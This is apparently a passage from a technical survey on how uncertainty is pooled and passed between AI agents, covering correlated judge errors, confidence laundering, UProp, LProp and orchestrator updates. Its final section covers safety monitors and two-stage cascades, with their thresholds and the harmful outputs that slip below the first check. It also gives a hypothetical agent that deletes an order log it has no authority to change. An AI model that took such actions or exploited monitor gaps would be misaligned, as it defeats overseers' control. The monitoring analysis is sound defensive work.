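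Other situations need other formulas. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this with two reported probabilities, 0.3 and 0.8. If they come from independent evidence and the prior odds are even, the combined probability is 0.63. If a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English or the American city, and each report applies to one of them, the combined probability is the average, 0.55. If the reports are the chances that two independently written programs pass a test, the probability that at least one passes is 0.86. All three results are above one half, so a developer who checked only yes-or-no accuracy would not notice a wrong formula.

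### Counting the same evidence twice

Two copies of one model that make the same errors provide only one piece of evidence. Suppose the prior odds are even and each copy reports 0.9. Adding their log odds gives 2.197 + 2.197 = 4.394, or a probability of 98.8%. But the true probability is still 90%, because the copies make the same errors and are right in 90% of such cases.

Tammet and colleagues show that averaging the log odds of two reports gives exactly the right answer when both repeat the same evidence. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that some researchers advocate this average for independent, calibrated judgments, but it is too cautious for those.

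Partial overlap is harder to correct, because the reports don't show how much evidence the models share. Suppose two models read the same passage, which contributes 2.0 to the log odds of a claim, and each has private evidence worth 0.5. Both report log odds of 2.5, or 92%, but the correct total is 3.0, or 95%. If the passage contributed only 0.5 and each model's private evidence contributed 2.0, both would still report 92%, but the correct total would be 4.5, or 98.9%.

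A system can resolve this by recording what each conclusion depends on. Suppose two arguments support a dose. Both need the patient's record to be current, which has a probability of 0.8, and each needs a different drug table to be correct, which has a probability of 0.9. Each argument therefore holds with probability 0.72. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 0.92 that at least one holds. The method Tammet and colleagues describe keeps the list of premises and counts the record only once, which gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 0.79.

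Without such a record, a developer can use labelled cases to estimate how much to reduce the combined confidence. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of open models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They calibrated each model's confidence separately before combining the two. When the models agreed, the method added their log odds and multiplied the sum by a fitted weight. The best weight was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median weight, two confidences of 90% combine to 94.6%, compared with 98.8% at a weight of 1.

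For their main method, the discount reduced ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated it. Because the method applies one weight to every case, the discount hardly changed the ranking of answers and corrects only the average overlap. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns a separate weight for each forecaster from past forecasts.

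### Adding overconfident reports

Overconfidence compounds when reports are combined, even if the evidence is independent. Suppose the prior odds are even and a component's reports of 0.9 are correct only 80% of the time. A single report implies a 10% chance of error, when the true rate is 20%, twice as high. Two reports together imply a 1.2% chance of error, when the true rate is 5.9%. Three imply 0.14%, when the true rate is 1.5%, eleven times as high.

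When components are overconfident, each report adds its own excess to the combined log odds, so calibration that is good enough for one component can be too poor for a system that combines ten. Developers should recalibrate each component before combining their reports, then check the calibration of the result. If every report's log odds are twice what the evidence justifies, halving the sum corrects it exactly, as Tammet and colleagues point out. Halving also corrects for two duplicated reports, so a fitted discount below 1 doesn't show whether the components are overconfident or repeat each other's evidence.

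### How often different models make the same mistake

Different models that answer the same question often work from the same information, so their reports are independent only to the extent that they err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

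Later work has found similar overlap among models that judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. If ρ stays the same, this number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges a developer adds. The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses, where each judge had to pick the better response in each pair.

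| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models came from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number. The mixed panel still did slightly worse in a majority vote than the three frontier models alone, because a plain vote gives weak judges the same weight as strong ones. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% versus 68.0%).

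Even unanimous agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions. But on a set of response pairs, the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes.

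A majority vote can therefore do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

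### What exact reports can leave out

Combining two exact probabilities may reveal nothing about a question that the facts behind them would settle. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely. Whichever type an agent sees, there is a 50% chance that the other agent's type matches it, so both correctly report 50%. No formula can determine from those reports whether the delivery matches the order, but the agents can find out by telling each other which type they saw.

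Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as the information about the outcome that is lost even when every report is exact. Let Y be the outcome, P\* the exact reports and U all the private evidence. The loss is

$$\Delta_P=H(Y\mid S,P^*)-H(Y\mid S,U)=I(Y;U\mid S,P^*)$$

The entropy H is the best average logarithmic score achievable with the information after the bar. The conditional mutual information I measures how much the private evidence would add to the reports. With the connectors, the best score is 0.693 nats from the reports and 0 from the facts, so the reporting loss is 0.693 nats. With the independent sensors, the reporting loss is zero.

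A radio decoder avoids this loss because it receives a reliability for each symbol and has the rule that connects the symbols. The connector agents could avoid it too by reporting probabilities for what they observed instead of for the final question. If each agent is 95% sure that its connector is type A, the reader can compute the chance of a match as 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Soft information is therefore most useful when it describes the parts of a problem and a later component has the rule for combining them.

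In a larger version of the task, the order and the product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating. The product was suitable if the connectors matched and both ratings met the order's requirements. Chu and Shen used four of the 64 combinations for development and tested the other 60. Pooling the probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while using the underlying facts gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported exact probabilities, so the errors did not come from their estimates. A smaller Gemma model got the same totals.

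The figure of 44 is slightly below the 46 that always answering "unsuitable" would get right, since only 18 of the 64 combinations are suitable. Pooling exact reports also gets 46 right. The pooled probabilities still carry some information, with a logarithmic score of about 0.50, which is better than the 0.59 from always reporting the base rate. Even the best possible use of the reports would only reach 0.44, so most of the loss comes from the reports and not from the formula.

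To test whether the reporting loss predicts what models lose in practice, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor reading and one bit of a code. Whether the two bits were equal was a further clue about the machine, but neither bit was informative on its own. They varied the reliability of the sensors and of this clue. The observed penalty is the score from pooled reports minus the score of a model that read all the facts.

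| Sensor reliability | Error rate of the clue | Reporting loss | Penalty, Qwen 27B | Penalty, Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.244 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.338 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.551 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.375 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.306 | 0.325 | 0.282 |
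| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.150 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For Qwen 27B, the penalty was within 0.020 nats of the reporting loss in all nine settings. Perfect agents would match the reporting loss exactly, so the larger model reported and read almost perfectly. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse, with penalties that differed from the reporting loss by up to 0.30 nats, even after leaving out 19 cases in which its reader gave an invalid answer. With the most reliable sensors, its probability reports were off by 0.19 on average. A developer can therefore use the reporting loss to judge a message format, but needs to test a particular model to learn its actual penalty.

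### When the reader misuses a complete message

Sending all the facts helps only if the receiving model can use them. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a manual listing whether each error code meant the machine needed service, and another agent knew the code. With 1,024 codes, a compact encoding of the whole manual fitted into a 256-token message. Qwen 27B received the complete manual and the code in all 25 cases but answered only 22 correctly, and two of its three errors were confident. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly.

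Sending the code first, so that the other agent could reply with just the relevant entry, also gave 25 correct answers and needed only 28 tokens of messages. But it used about 42,600 tokens of computation per case, compared with 5,100 for reading the whole manual. It also depends on the agents passing on the code, which Gemma failed to do in 32 of 50 exchanges. The smaller Qwen model sometimes left the code out too, and in 17 of the 18 errors that followed, the reader gave a probability of 0 or 1 without having seen the question.

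In these synthetic tasks, the agents know the exact probability distributions, all answers are yes or no, and the models have at most 27 billion parameters. Nobody could calculate a hospital's reporting loss this way, because nobody knows how its patients, drugs and records are jointly distributed. The connector example still applies to real systems, since it depends only on the structure of the question. It is still unknown whether frontier models misread complete messages as often as the Qwen model did.

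### What a soft interface costs

Graded information takes up capacity that a system could use for something else. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) derives limits for a receiver whose own memory flips bits at random, for example because of radiation in orbit. If the receiver can store m bits per task and each stored bit carries at most C bits of information, a receiver that goes directly from the signal to its answer can use at most mC bits. If one stage decodes the signal and a second sees only the decoded result, the information has to pass through the faulty memory twice, and the limit falls to mC/2 even when the memory is divided optimally between the two stages.

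A soft interface avoids this halving by giving the second stage access to the original signal. But storing L soft values of w bits each takes wL bits of the budget, which lowers the limit to (m − wL)C. Suppose m is 1,000 and 1% of stored bits flip, so C is about 0.92. The limit is 919 bits without an interface and 460 with a hard one. With 100 soft values, the limit is 643 bits if each value takes 3 bits, but only 184 if each takes 8, far below the limit with a hard interface.

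"Soft" has a narrower meaning here than in most engineering. If the second stage receives detailed reliabilities but can't consult the original signal, Liu and colleagues still count the interface as hard, and the halving still applies. Their results concern faulty hardware and don't measure any language model, but AI components also have limited room for messages and limited computation to read them. In the sensor task, the readings were sufficient and took 24 tokens, while the three probability reports took 33.6 tokens on average and required four model calls instead of one.

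### Which AI systems meet the conditions for soft decoding

A receiver needs a roughly correct model of its noise, which for an AI component means calibrated probabilities. A physical sensor or an automatic check with a measured error rate meets this condition. A language model can come close on a stable task with regular recalibration, as the rescaled probabilities for tool calls did. A model doesn't meet the condition if it moves to a new task without labelled cases or if its provider changes it without notice.

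Independence is much harder to achieve. Components can come close if they use separate evidence, as when one model reads the patient's blood test and another reads a photograph of the medicine's label. Combining strong and weak models helps a little. Repeated samples from one model, copies of it, and several frontier models reading the same text aren't independent. Radio engineers can spread a burst of noise over many blocks by interlacing, but developers have no comparable way to spread out a misconception that all their models learned from the same data. They can at best measure the overlap and discount for it.

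All the components must also report on the same claim, using the same scale. Yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions with fixed answers meet this condition once the developer has converted every score to a probability. Free-text answers nearly meet it if the system groups them by meaning, although grouping errors then affect the result. If one component estimates whether a dose is correct and another estimates whether the order is permitted, the sum of their log odds is not a valid estimate for either claim.

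Soft values correct errors only where there is redundancy, and many AI systems have little. Redundancy can come from a second source for the same dose or from a rule that connects several outputs, such as the requirement that single doses add up to the daily total. If only one model receives the question and passes on its answer, downstream components cannot correct that answer, however precise its confidence. The confidence can still trigger a check or a repeat request, much as a receiver can request retransmission of a doubtful block.

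The reports must preserve the information the next component needs. Probabilities for the final question are enough when each component's evidence bears on it separately, as with the sensors, but not when the answer depends on how facts fit together, which is common in checking orders, contracts or computer code. In those cases, components should pass on the facts themselves, with a probability for each doubtful one.

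Turbo decoders also subtract what they received from each other before passing on their results. An AI system can imitate this by recording each component's probability before any component sees another's answer, along with a forecast from the shared evidence alone. Agents in a free debate can't do this reliably, because once an agent has read another's argument, its new confidence mixes borrowed evidence with its own, and no one can subtract the borrowed part exactly.

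## How uncertainty is lost or kept in handoffs between AI agents

A component can account for an earlier component's uncertainty only if the message between them includes it. In most handoffs between AI agents, the message contains only the intermediate result.

Suppose the hospital uses a chain of four components to answer the nurse's question about the antibiotic dose. The first, a query agent, has to turn the question into a search. The patient has weak kidneys, but the agent has no information on whether the patient is on dialysis. It gives a probability of 0.52 to searching for the dose limit without dialysis and 0.48 to searching for the limit with dialysis, so it searches for the limit without dialysis. A retriever returns passages from the drug reference, a writer drafts "1 gram a day", and a verifier compares the draft with the passages and approves it.

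| Component | What it passes on | Its confidence | What the confidence is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query agent | One search query | 0.52 | The patient is not on dialysis |
| Retriever | Two passages | 0.98 | The passages answer the query |
| Writer | "1 gram a day" | 0.97 | The draft follows from the passages |
| Verifier | "Approved" | 0.99 | The draft agrees with the passages |

The near-tie disappears at the first handoff, when the query agent sends a single query, the same one it would have sent if it had been 99% sure. If patients on dialysis have a different limit, the approved dose has at most a 52% chance of being right, even if every later component does its job perfectly and is well calibrated on its own claims. The verifier can catch a miscopied figure but not a wrong choice of query, because it checks against the passages that query retrieved.

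If the message had included both options, the system could have run both searches. The doubt would matter only if the two limits differed, and one question to the nurse would then resolve it.

### When different states produce the same message

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for the failure in which an interface turns a fragile decision into a well-formed query, answer or data field, and later components trust that output more than the decision warrants. The paper describes the interface as a function Φ that takes π, the agent's probabilities for everything it might send, and returns the one thing it does send.

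In their example, an agent chooses among three queries. In one state it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. An interface that sends the most probable query sends the same one in both cases:

$$\Phi(\pi_1)=\Phi(\pi_2)=q_1$$

The entropy is 0.23 nats in the first state and 1.10 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The message doesn't show this difference, just as a hard-decision radio receiver outputs the same bit for voltages of 0.1 and 1.5.

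An alternative is to let the next component estimate the risk afresh. Shi and colleagues consider this useful and often necessary, but no substitute for passing the uncertainty on. An estimate g that depends only on the message must be the same for both states:

$$g(\Phi(\pi_1))=g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

A fresh estimate can therefore flag a query that looks poor, but it can't separate a firm choice from a near-tie.

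This proof applies only to a component that receives nothing but the message. A verifier that also had the nurse's question could notice that the question doesn't mention dialysis. It could also send the question to the query agent ten more times and find that about half of the resulting queries are about dialysis. The verifier can therefore recover the near-tie while the question and the agent are still available, but it has to repeat the agent's work to do so.

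Later handoffs can also hide uncertainty. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the summary passed to the writer component mentions only Zimmer and his birth in Germany, so the writer has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

### A test of four kinds of message

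Shi and colleagues measured how much uncertainty different messages preserve, using Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. The model wrote a search query, read the web results and answered. The team repeated this 20 times per question and used the semantic entropy of the answers to label the model's uncertainty as high or low. A classifier was then used to predict that label from one of four messages.

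| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and information from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone revealed little about how uncertain the model had been. HotpotQA's difficulty ratings didn't predict its uncertainty either, since the model was highly uncertain on 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones.

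These results support the claim that answers hide uncertainty, but only for one small model on one set of questions. The labels describe how consistent the model's answers were, not whether they were correct, so the test doesn't show that any of the messages would help a later component catch errors. About 79% of the questions in the difficulty analysis counted as highly uncertain, so if the classifier's test questions had the same mix, always predicting "high" would have been as accurate as predicting from the description in words.

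The experiment also doesn't show that the message has to contain hidden states. The sender could run the hidden-state classifier itself and send the one number it produces for each case, which would have the same AUROC of 0.874. The result therefore supports sending a better score as much as it supports sending a richer message. Hidden states might still be worth sending if the receiver needs to know what the doubt is about, but predicting a high or low label doesn't test that.

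### Uncertainty that a step inherits

Even a system that measures uncertainty at every step can miss doubts that arose earlier. Once the query agent has chosen a query, the writer sees clear passages and has little reason to hesitate. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, therefore divide the uncertainty of a decision Y<sub>t</sub> into the step's own uncertainty and what it inherits from earlier decisions:

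$$H(Y_t\mid x)=\underbrace{H(Y_t\mid Y_{1:t-1},x)}_{\text{own}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(Y_t;Y_i\mid Y_{i+1:t-1},x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

Here x is the original task. The first term is the entropy that remains once all earlier decisions are fixed. The second measures how much the current decision depends on earlier ones, by adding up its mutual information with each of them.

Suppose the writer in the hospital chain gives 1 gram a probability of 0.97 and half a gram 0.03 if the query omits dialysis, and the reverse if the query includes it. The writer's own entropy is 0.135 nats in both cases. Before the query agent chooses a query, the probability that the chain ends with 1 gram is 0.519, so the entropy of the final dose is 0.692 nats. The difference of 0.558 nats is inherited from the query agent's choice. A monitor that measured only the writer's entropy would capture about a fifth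 of the total.

An exact calculation would have to follow every possible path through the task, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp samples instead. At each step it draws ten possible decisions, picks one at random and continues from there until the task ends. It repeats the whole process ten times. It estimates a step's own uncertainty from the probabilities of the sampled decisions, and the uncertainty inherited from the step before by

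$$-\log\sum_{n=1}^{N}K_N\bigl(d(y_{t-1}^{(n)},\,y_{t-1}^{(k)})\bigr)$$

In this formula, y<sup>(k)</sup> is the decision that the run followed, the y<sup>(n)</sup> are the N sampled decisions, d is the difference between the texts of two decisions, and K<sub>N</sub> is a function that shrinks as d grows. The estimate is higher when the sampled decisions differ more from the one the run followed. UProp adds up both kinds of uncertainty over all steps, adjusts for the length of the run, and averages over the ten runs.

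This estimate leaves out the current decision Y<sub>t</sub>, so UProp measures how scattered the earlier decisions were, not whether they affected the current one. If the dose limit were the same with and without dialysis, the writer would inherit no uncertainty about the dose, but UProp's estimate would be just as high. Duan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the right value if sufficiently similar decisions lead to similar next steps. But queries that differ by one word, such as "with" and "without", can lead to different next steps.

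They tested UProp with five models on tasks in a Linux operating system and on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They compared it with seven methods designed for single answers, averaging each method's scores over the steps. On the Linux tasks, UProp's mean AUROC for detecting failures was 0.771, and the best other method's was 0.748. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model, and removing the step's own part lowered it by 1 to 7.

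Inherited uncertainty therefore adds useful information, but the gains are modest and the sampling takes a lot of compute, since UProp generates about 100 decisions for every step of a task. UProp also produces only a score for the run, which a downstream component can use to stop or ask for help, but not to choose which alternative to try.

### Keeping the alternatives open to revision

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the confidence-laundering argument, keeps the alternatives in the message. The first component, or source, sends a list of candidate answers. Each candidate a<sub>i</sub> has a weight w<sub>i</sub> and a vector h<sub>i</sub> of 64 numbers, and the weights sum to one. To produce the vector for a multiple-choice question, the source appends the candidate to its prompt, records the model's final hidden state and compresses it.

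The receiver never sees the source's private evidence. When new evidence arrives, it revises the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_i=(1-\alpha)\,b_i+\alpha\,p_i,\qquad w_i^{\text{new}}\propto\tilde w_i\,e^{\rho_i}$$

The first step mixes the inherited weight b<sub>i</sub> with p<sub>i</sub>, the candidate's probability based on the new evidence alone. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much the mix relies on the new evidence. The second step raises or lowers each candidate's weight by a correction ρ<sub>i</sub>, which a small trained network computes from the candidate's vector and the new evidence. The receiver then rescales the weights so they add up to one. On yes-or-no questions α is zero, so only the correction changes the weights.

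The next table shows a recorded case involving a four-option statistics exam question. The source favoured D, which was wrong. The receiver then got a worked derivation, followed by a check of it.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message from the source | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.916 |
| After the derivation | 0.005 | 0.769 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| After the check | 0.007 | 0.873 | 0.008 | 0.112 |

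The odds of B against D went from about 1:18 to 3.5:1 after the derivation. A score alone would have been misleading, because the source was 92% confident in the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues picked this case after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

The main tests used two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on StrategyQA, HotpotQA, mathematics questions from MMLU, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The source received one part of the evidence, and the receiver got the rest later. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set. With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, its AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.704 for the best of four other methods, and it used 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,489 for UProp.

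This comparison favours LProp, which was trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions per task. UProp and two of the other methods only produce scores, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model reconsidered its answer. A more informative experiment kept the model and evidence fixed and varied what the source sent. The table gives the number of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

| Message from the source | BoolQ (1,000 questions) | StrategyQA (480) | Mathematics (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
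|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer, before revision) | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only, best of three receivers | 819 | 334 | 283 | 247 |
| Text summary of its evidence, 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and vectors | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Probabilities alone helped least because they leave out the facts behind them, as the earlier example of the two connectors would suggest. The vectors did best on every set, but the text summary was never more than two percentage points behind. The 95% interval for LProp's accuracy in the main BoolQ test was about 2.3 points on either side, so the vectors' small advantage over a message that people can read may partly be chance.

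LProp can't recover an answer that was never on the list, so it could not have recovered dialysis if the query agent had never considered it. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four sampled answers, LProp corrected only 21 of the 267 answers that were initially wrong.

### What a message can carry

To convey the near-tie, the query agent in the hospital chain could send the score 0.52, the words "unclear whether the patient is on dialysis", both queries with their probabilities, or its hidden states.

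| Form | Cost | Can people read it? | Does it work between different models? | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A few tokens to send, though computing it may take repeated samples | Yes, if it names the claim | Yes, after calibration | Proceed, check or stop |
| Reason in words | Tens to hundreds of tokens | Yes | Yes | Choose a remedy, such as asking the nurse |
| Alternatives with probabilities | Usually several samples | Yes, if the list is short | Yes, if both models identify the options in the same way | Try another option, or revise the probabilities later |
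| Hidden states | Few or no extra tokens, but storage, access to the model's internals and training | No | Not without retraining | Revise its answer using information that the text may lack |

A score is enough when the receiver only has to decide whether to have somebody check the result. The receiver can't use a score to choose between repeating the search and asking the nurse, but it can use a reason stated in words. On HotpotQA, a reason also preserved more of the small model's uncertainty than the score did. But a reason's usefulness depends on its phrasing, and a model's words may not match its internal confidence. The receiver also can't calculate with a phrase like "somewhat unclear".

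For most chains of agents, the best handoff is probably a short list of alternatives with probabilities and a brief reason. The next component can use the list to act on the uncertainty, and a pharmacist can read it in the log. The list only needs alternatives that would change the result. Two phrasings of the same search can share one entry, so that differences in wording don't look like uncertainty.

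Hidden states suit a narrower case, where one developer runs the same open model at every step and has labelled examples to train the receiver. The LProp receiver may need retraining whenever the underlying model changes. It also can't work with commercial frontier models, because their providers don't return activations. If people have to inspect the handoffs, Shi and colleagues recommend sending a readable summary along with the hidden states.

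### What must accompany a score

A bare 0.99 from the verifier invites misuse, because the order program could take it for the probability that the dose is right. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey of how such signals move through systems, define what a component needs to know to interpret one. They write it as

$$u=\langle s,\,o,\,d,\,r,\,(a,c)\rangle$$

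where s is the signal itself, o is what it is about, d is the decision it is for, r is the place where it becomes available, a is the actor whose uncertainty it expresses, and c is the actor that uses it. The next table fills in these fields for two scores from the hospital chain.

| Field | Query agent's score | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| What it is about | Whether the patient is on dialysis | Whether the draft agrees with the passages |
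| Decision it is for | Run a second search or ask the nurse | Return the draft to the writer or release it |
| Where it is available | Shared task record | Shared task record |
| Whose uncertainty it is | The query agent's | The verifier's |
| Who uses it | The program that runs the chain | The program that runs the chain |

These fields can change as a signal moves through a system. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an employee asks an assistant whether a contractor can get an exception to the rules for buying a laptop. The surrounding system turns the model's internal confidence in its draft answer into a score, which it can use to hold the draft back. If support for the draft remains weak, the employee sees a warning that the policy documents may not cover contractors. The uncertainty is now about missing information instead of the draft, and a person has to act on it. If the problem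 recurs, an auditor may see a record that questions about contractors often need human review.

How accurate a score has to be depends on the decision it is used for. A score used to order drafts for review only has to rank them well. A score that triggers an automatic action has to be reliable near the threshold, and one that supports an audit needs a clear record of which cases it covers. A developer who tested a score for ranking would have to test it again before using it to release orders automatically.

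The list would be more useful if it also recorded the evidence behind the signal and the cases on which the developer calibrated the score. Recording the evidence would let a component that combines several scores tell what evidence the scores share. Xia and colleagues intend their scheme for describing and comparing systems, and the example shows how it could prevent a misreading but not how often it would.

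### Keeping the probabilities in the orchestrating layer

When uncertainty is passed from agent to agent, every agent in the chain has to preserve it. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose that the orchestrator, the program that decides which model or tool to call next, track uncertainty instead. It would keep probabilities for whatever matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests or what caused a server failure. It would use each agent's message as evidence to update them, much as a navigation system uses noisy sensor readings. The language models themselves wouldn't have to reason with probabilities.

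Let r<sub>t</sub>(y) be the orchestrator's probability for outcome y after message t. When agent i sends the message z<sub>t</sub>, the update is

$$r_t(y)\propto r_{t-1}(y)\left[\frac{q_i(y\mid z_t)}{p_0(y)}\right]^{\alpha_i}$$

Here p<sub>0</sub>(y) is the probability before any messages, and q<sub>i</sub>(y | z<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of y given this message alone, which the developer estimates from past tasks with known outcomes. The exponent α<sub>i</sub> is lower for less reliable agents. For a yes-or-no outcome, taking log odds gives

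$$\ell(r_t)=\ell(r_{t-1})+\alpha_i\bigl[\ell(q_i)-\ell(p_0)\bigr]$$

This is the addition rule for private evidence from the previous section, with a weight for each source.

In the hospital chain, the orchestrator would start with a probability of 0.52 that the patient is not on dialysis. The verifier's approval is equally likely whether or not the patient is on dialysis, so q<sub>i</sub> equals p<sub>0</sub> and the probability stays at 0.52, however many more approvals follow.

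Suppose another agent then searches the hospital's records and finds no dialysis appointments. If such a search finds none for 95% of patients who are not on dialysis and 20% of those who are, the evidence favours "not on dialysis" by a factor of 4.75. The probability that the patient is not on dialysis rises to 84% with a weight of 1 and to 70% with a weight of 0.5.

The orchestrator uses the same probabilities to decide whether more information is worth getting. At 84%, the patient still has a 16% chance of being on dialysis. If a wrong dose is as bad as the burden of eight pharmacist's checks, the remaining doubt carries an expected loss of about 1.3 checks. Asking the nurse is worthwhile if it settles the question and is less of a burden than 1.3 checks.

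This design works with closed models because it needs only their messages. But the orchestrator has to detect the near-tie, by sampling the query agent several times or asking it for alternatives. It also has to track the right possibilities. An orchestrator that tracked only whether the draft matched the passages would make an uncertain answer look certain, as the original chain did.

The update also assumes that the agents provide independent evidence, which isn't true of agents that share a model, a prompt or a search tool. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend giving such agents less weight or explicitly modeling what they share. They also suggest setting the weights according to each agent's total logarithmic loss on past tasks. As written, this rule could give a good agent that the orchestrator consults often less weight than a poor one it rarely consults, because the total grows with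 every use. Using the average loss would avoid this.

Papamarkou and colleagues offer their examples as starting points, not finished algorithms. They acknowledge little evidence that current systems, which rely on prompts and fixed workflows, perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities. They expect the benefits mainly in long tasks that involve many tools and where errors have serious consequences. Testing this would require running the same agents under orchestrators with and without explicit probabilities, comparing the errors and the number of calls, and checking how well the probabilities match the outcomes.

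## Monitors and reviewers that act on graded scores

A monitor can act on the monitored model's confidence in its own output, or on a separate estimate of the probability that something is wrong, such as that a request is harmful or an action is forbidden. The model's confidence can't replace that estimate. Suppose someone asks an agent in the hospital's system to free up disk space, and the agent prepares to delete the log of past orders, which it has no authority to change. The agent may be 99% confident, and right, that the command will work, so a monitor that read only this confidence would raise no alarm. A monitor that read an estimate of the probability that the action is forbidden could raise one. Because that estimate is graded, the monitor could also use it to decide how much further to check each case.

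### How a cascade decides

Checking every output with a model as capable as the one that wrote it could double the cost of running the system. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on unclear cases. If the cheap check gives an output a probability q of being harmful, a cascade with two thresholds works as follows:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{release the output} & \text{if } q\le\tau_1\\ \text{run the expensive check} & \text{if } \tau_1<q<\tau_2\\ \text{block the output} & \text{if } q\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

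The thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose releasing a harmful output costs L, blocking a harmless one costs B, and the expensive check costs C<sub>2</sub> and is always right. Releasing the output then costs qL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)B. The expensive check is the best option when it costs less than either, which means

$$\frac{C_2}{L}<q<1-\frac{C_2}{B}$$

If missing a harm is 200 times as bad as running the check, and wrongly blocking an output is 10 times as bad, the system should release outputs whose probability of harm is below 0.005, block those above 0.9 and check the rest. This is the pharmacist's review rule with the added option of blocking a draft without checking it. A check that takes more resources and makes mistakes is less useful, so the system should check a narrower range of probabilities.

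If the cheap check costs C<sub>1</sub> and a fraction e of outputs goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per output is

$$C=C_1+e\,C_2$$

If the first check costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of outputs, the average cost per output is 0.43 C<sub>2</sub>. Harmful outputs that score below τ<sub>1</sub> never reach the second check. If the first check escalates 95% of harmful outputs and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful outputs.

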